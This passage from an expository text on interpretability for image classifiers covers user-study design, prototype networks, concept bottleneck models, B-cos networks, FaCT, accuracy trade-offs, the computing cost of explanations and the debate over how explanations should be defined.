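Thirty people per group is a reasonable start. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, groups of this size give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 points. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 per person, so three groups of 30 would cost $126 at that rate, before fees.

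If the classifier is meant to support a decision, participants should make that decision during the test. A study of a tool for doctors should compare doctors working alone, doctors who see only the prediction, and doctors who also see the explanation. The doctors should state their diagnosis even when they agree with the AI. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) instead counts the AI's suggestion as the participant's decision whenever the participant rates their agreement above neutral. If the AI is accurate, an explanation that only made people more likely to agree with it would then appear to improve diagnosis.

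## How interpretability research differs from work on accuracy and speed

A user study measures how well an explanation works for one task and one group of people, and the result can change with the mix of images. Accuracy and speed are easier to measure. A classifier that labels 85% of ImageNet's test images correctly is more accurate than one that labels 80% correctly, regardless of how the two networks work internally.

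| | Accuracy | Speed | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | More correct labels | The same labels with less time, memory or energy | A true and usable account of how a model reaches its outputs |
| Product | A classifier or a way of training one | A smaller or faster classifier | A heatmap, a named concept, a counterfactual image or a self-explaining model |
| Measure of success | Share of held-out images labelled correctly | Time or operations per image at a given accuracy | Disputed: deletion curves, randomization, planted cues, people's predictions |
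| Typical failure | The classifier relies on a shortcut that also works on the test images | The classifier gets worse on rare cases, or is fast on only one kind of chip | The explanation looks convincing but misdescribes the classifier |

Interpretability researchers also publish numbers, but they disagree about what these measure. Tests that randomize a network's weights and tests that blur the highlighted regions rank the same heatmap methods in nearly opposite orders. In the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, one faithfulness measure gave no usable ranking. On a second, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 for ResNet-50 and −0.09 for MaxViT-S, a vision transformer. Readers can't tell from these scores alone whether Grad-CAM is less faithful on MaxViT-S or the measure works less well there.

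The aims can also conflict, because removing a shortcut may lower a classifier's accuracy on a test set where the shortcut still works.

### The case against explaining black boxes

If researchers can't settle which explanation of a black box is right, a developer could instead build a classifier that needs no separate explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using such models where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine and criminal justice. An explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Rudin expects attempts to explain black boxes to perpetuate bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

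Researchers can test whether such models exist for images by training a self-explaining model and an ordinary network with a matching design on the same data.

### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Rudin was one of the authors. The network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs:

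1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors.
2. The program measures the distance d between each vector and each learned prototype, and turns it into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the grid.
4. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities.

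With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2, while a squared distance of 1 gives 0.69. Training moves each class's prototypes towards parts of that class's images and away from parts of other classes' images. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same class, so that it can show the prototype as part of a real photograph. For one image of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a head prototype and 4.4 for a wing prototype.

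Because the last step is a weighted sum, a reader can see what each prototype contributed. If a horse classifier had a prototype that showed a source tag, the reader could see this shortcut.

The earlier steps are as hard to read as in any deep network. Two patches may have similar vectors for a reason that a person can't see. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore also explains the prototypes, by measuring how much properties such as colour, shape and texture affect each similarity. A vector in the grid can also depend on pixels far outside the patch that the program displays. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that a class's prototypes are often repetitive, so they look for more distinct parts by clustering the features of large pretrained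 models.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model, like the one the dermatologists used, predicts the class from named properties instead of matching patches. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary network into one. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train the network to minimize

label error + λ × concept error,

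where λ sets how closely the neurons must match the concepts. Training requires images with concept labels, but using the model does not. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray can correct that value, and the model recomputes its grade.

On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 instead of 0.441 on a four-level scale of severity. Its ten concepts were signs that radiologists use to assign the grade. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the model used 112 concepts such as wing colour and mislabelled 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The error rose to 24.0% when Koh and colleagues trained the two halves of the model separately, so that the species labels could not influence the concept neurons.

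### A more accurate model whose concepts explain less

Later researchers raised the accuracy of concept bottleneck models on CUB. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of that accuracy in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. One of the models they audited was a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a vector as well as a score and predicts the species from the vectors. For each model, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

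| | Concept bottleneck model | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy from its concept scores alone | 57.2% | 52.2% |

A researcher interested in accuracy would choose the CEM. But the concept scores, which users read and correct, account for less of its accuracy. The information missing from the scores is in the vectors, since a linear classifier trained on the vectors reached 68.6%.

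The models in the table learned from concept labels for each photograph. Most studies follow Koh and colleagues and give all photographs of a species the same labels, even when a photograph doesn't show the bird's tail, for example. These species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that reported only what was visible would have a concept accuracy of about 82%. The audited models reached about 95%. They could only do this by recognizing the species and filling in its typical properties.

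The true concepts also contain too little information to explain the models' accuracy. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on each photograph's annotations alone, the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. Models trained on species-level labels exceed 70%. The 37.5% is only a rough limit, because the annotations are noisy (a single online worker labelled each photograph) and a network may notice shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

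One experiment tested how the extra information gets into the concept scores by varying how much of the photograph each score could depend on. Classification using the scores was 72% accurate for a ResNet-50 that could use the whole bird, 43% for a network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% for one limited to 9 by 9 pixels. Much of the extra information therefore came from outside the patch that showed the concept, although the networks may also have differed in other ways.

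Even small patches did not guarantee that a model used the right part of the image. After training on species-level labels, the model with 33-pixel patches often located body, wing and tail concepts on the bird's head, which is a good guide to the species. It did this less when trained on labels for each photograph.

A final test blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the CEM, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user who saw only the concept scores would have had little idea why. Correcting the scores by hand may also mislead. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species instead of the beak, a user who changes it to match the beak in the image gives the rest of the model a value with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues did not test such corrections directly.

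*Measuring What Matters* (2026) found a similar side channel in a task with pictures of robots, where the list of concepts left out foot shape. The CEM's vectors still encoded foot shape, but the model made little use of it. CEM and two other kinds of model that pass on information beyond the listed concepts did no better than an ordinary network, even when the researchers corrected every error in the listed concepts.

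### B-cos networks

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, left the labels alone and changed the neurons. An ordinary neuron computes the product w · x, which can be large because the weights w point in the same direction as the input x or simply because either is long. A B-cos neuron has weights of length 1 and computes

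(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. Suppose that the input has length 1 and B is 2. If the weights point in exactly the same direction, the output is 1. If the cosine is 0.5, the output is 0.25, where a linear neuron with the same weights would give 0.5. A neuron can respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training makes the weights look like patterns in the images.

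For any one image, the network is equivalent to a matrix multiplication, f(x) = W(x)x. Multiplying a class's row of W(x) by the image, entry by entry, gives a heatmap whose values add up to the class's score, because the network has no biases. Vision transformers are an exception, since part of their score comes from the code for each patch's position. The network receives each colour value as both r and 1 − r, so black pixels can contribute, which they can't do in gradient times input.

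Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive heatmap for a class fell on the photograph of that class. The share was 90% for a B-cos ResNet-50 and 27% for Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients reached about 58% on the B-cos network, so part of the improvement came from the network rather than the explanation method.

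Contributions that sum exactly to the score may not predict the score when part of the image is masked, because the matrix W(x) changes with the image. For the two-region classifier with both regions visible, 0.4h + 0.6t and 0.1h + 0.9t both give the correct score of 1. With the tag masked, they give 0.4 and 0.1, but the real score is 0.6. To find the score without the tag, a developer has to mask it and run the network again.

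### FaCT

B-cos heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it is, so *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network. The sparse autoencoders described earlier analyse a network without being part of it. In FaCT, the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, so every score is computed from its features. The score is the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature's activity is a sum of contributions from pixels. In one image of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

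Examining a model's features can help explain its mistakes. FaCT labelled a basketball picture "volleyball", and the ordinary B-cos heatmaps did not make the reason clear. FaCT's features showed that the basketball and volleyball scores both drew on balls, jerseys and bare limbs, which appear in both sports.

When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted features in order of their contributions, the score fell faster than with the other measures of importance they tried. In early layers, though, much of the fall came from a few features that were active in every image, which the researchers suspect represent an average of the data. These features are a faithful part of the explanation, but they tell a reader little about any particular decision. In a study, 38 volunteers rated FaCT's features as much easier to interpret than the channels of a plain B-cos network, but the study did not test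 whether people could predict the model's decisions.

### How much accuracy is lost?

The table compares self-explaining models with ordinary networks of matching design.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, based on VGG-19 | Birds, cropped | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet, based on ResNet-152 | Birds, cropped | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
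| B-cos ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| B-cos ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| B-cos vision transformer, smallest | ImageNet | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| B-cos vision transformer, largest | ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.8% |

FaCT loses up to 3 points more, because its published comparison is with plain B-cos networks.

The results partly support Rudin. Several self-explaining models come within a percentage point of their counterparts' accuracy or exceed it, so a model can explain itself without losing accuracy. But the loss depends heavily on the design, and the counterpart is not always the most accurate network available. The most accurate B-cos network in the 2023 paper reached 80.2% on ImageNet, while the best vision transformer of 2020 had reached 88.55% with far more training data.

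Researchers can also recover accuracy in ways that weaken the explanation. De Santis and colleagues study models that discover their own concepts, and report that earlier ones were much less accurate than ordinary networks when limited to a few concepts. Their model nearly matches the accuracy of ordinary networks by giving each concept a vector, which it uses to compute the concept's weight for each image. The score is still a sum over concepts, but the vectors can carry information that the concepts' names don't convey, as they do in the CEM.

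Rudin's argument for interpretable models is strongest for tasks like grading knee X-rays, where experts already decide from a short list of visible signs. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts those signs first and then the grade from them, loses little accuracy on such tasks, and a doctor can check each sign. For tasks without such a list, a self-explaining model needs the same tests as a heatmap, including hiding the part of the image that a concept refers to. Even if a model's weights are readable, a large weight may belong to a suppressor variable, which improves the prediction without being related to the target itself.

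### When explanations improve accuracy or speed

The three kinds of research sometimes help one another in ways besides exposing shortcuts. Zeiler and Fergus used their deconvolution pictures to examine AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The first layer's filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and the second layer's pictures contained artefacts because the first layer moved its filters in steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and its steps from four pixels to two. The share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

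In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues started from bright spots that appeared on patches of plain background in attention maps. The vectors of these patches were unusually long and held information about the whole image, as if the network were using unimportant patches for storage. Giving the network a few extra vectors, called registers, removed the spots and somewhat improved the features for tasks that require a label for every pixel.

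In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used LRP to identify filters that could be removed to make a network faster. They added up each filter's relevance over a set of images and removed those with the lowest totals, which leaves fewer calculations per image.

None of these gains shows that the explanation was faithful. Zeiler and Fergus got the idea for a change from their pictures, and measuring the error showed that it worked, but it would have worked just as well if someone had guessed it. Guided Backpropagation, which grew out of the same deconvolution method, produces nearly the same picture for a network with random upper layers, so a picture can be useful to an engineer without showing why the network predicted a class. Pruning is an even weaker test, because the relevance scores only need to rank dispensable filters lowest and could be wrong about all the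 others.

### What an explanation costs

Explanations usually take extra computing time. Nishankar and colleagues measured the following averages per image.

| Method | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 27 |
| Gradient | 32 |
| AttnLRP (one network only) | 57 |
| Integrated Gradients | 480 |
| RISE | 670 |
| LIME | 1,488 |
| Occlusion | 11,011 |

At these speeds, heatmaps for a million images would take about seven hours with Grad-CAM and 127 days with occlusion. The settings and software probably affect the times as much as the method does, so small differences in such a table mean little. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds, less than the time for a single gradient, although it has to compute many gradients. RISE was much faster than occlusion, though it normally needs more runs of the classifier.

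Self-explaining models require much of the work before they are used. FaCT's autoencoder adds less than 0.2 milliseconds per image, but it has to be trained first. A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels, and the CUB dataset has 312 of them for each of its 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million in total.

### Definitions or better tests?

Researchers disagree about what the field should do next. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues trace the field's problems to missing definitions. The inventors of LIME, for example, never specified which features a correct explanation should highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Axioms such as sensitivity rule out some bad methods, but they don't define a correct explanation either. The European AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who deploy them can interpret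 the output, and without an agreed definition of a correct explanation, it is hard to say whether a heatmap meets that requirement.

Others want better tests of the methods that already exist. Nishankar and colleagues recommend relying less on single faithfulness correlations and more on benchmarks with known answers and tests of cause and effect. Saralajew and colleagues would use accuracy on CUB as supporting evidence when evaluating a new concept model, but not as the main criterion. These proposals are compatible with the call for definitions, since a test with known answers requires someone to decide what counts as a right answer.
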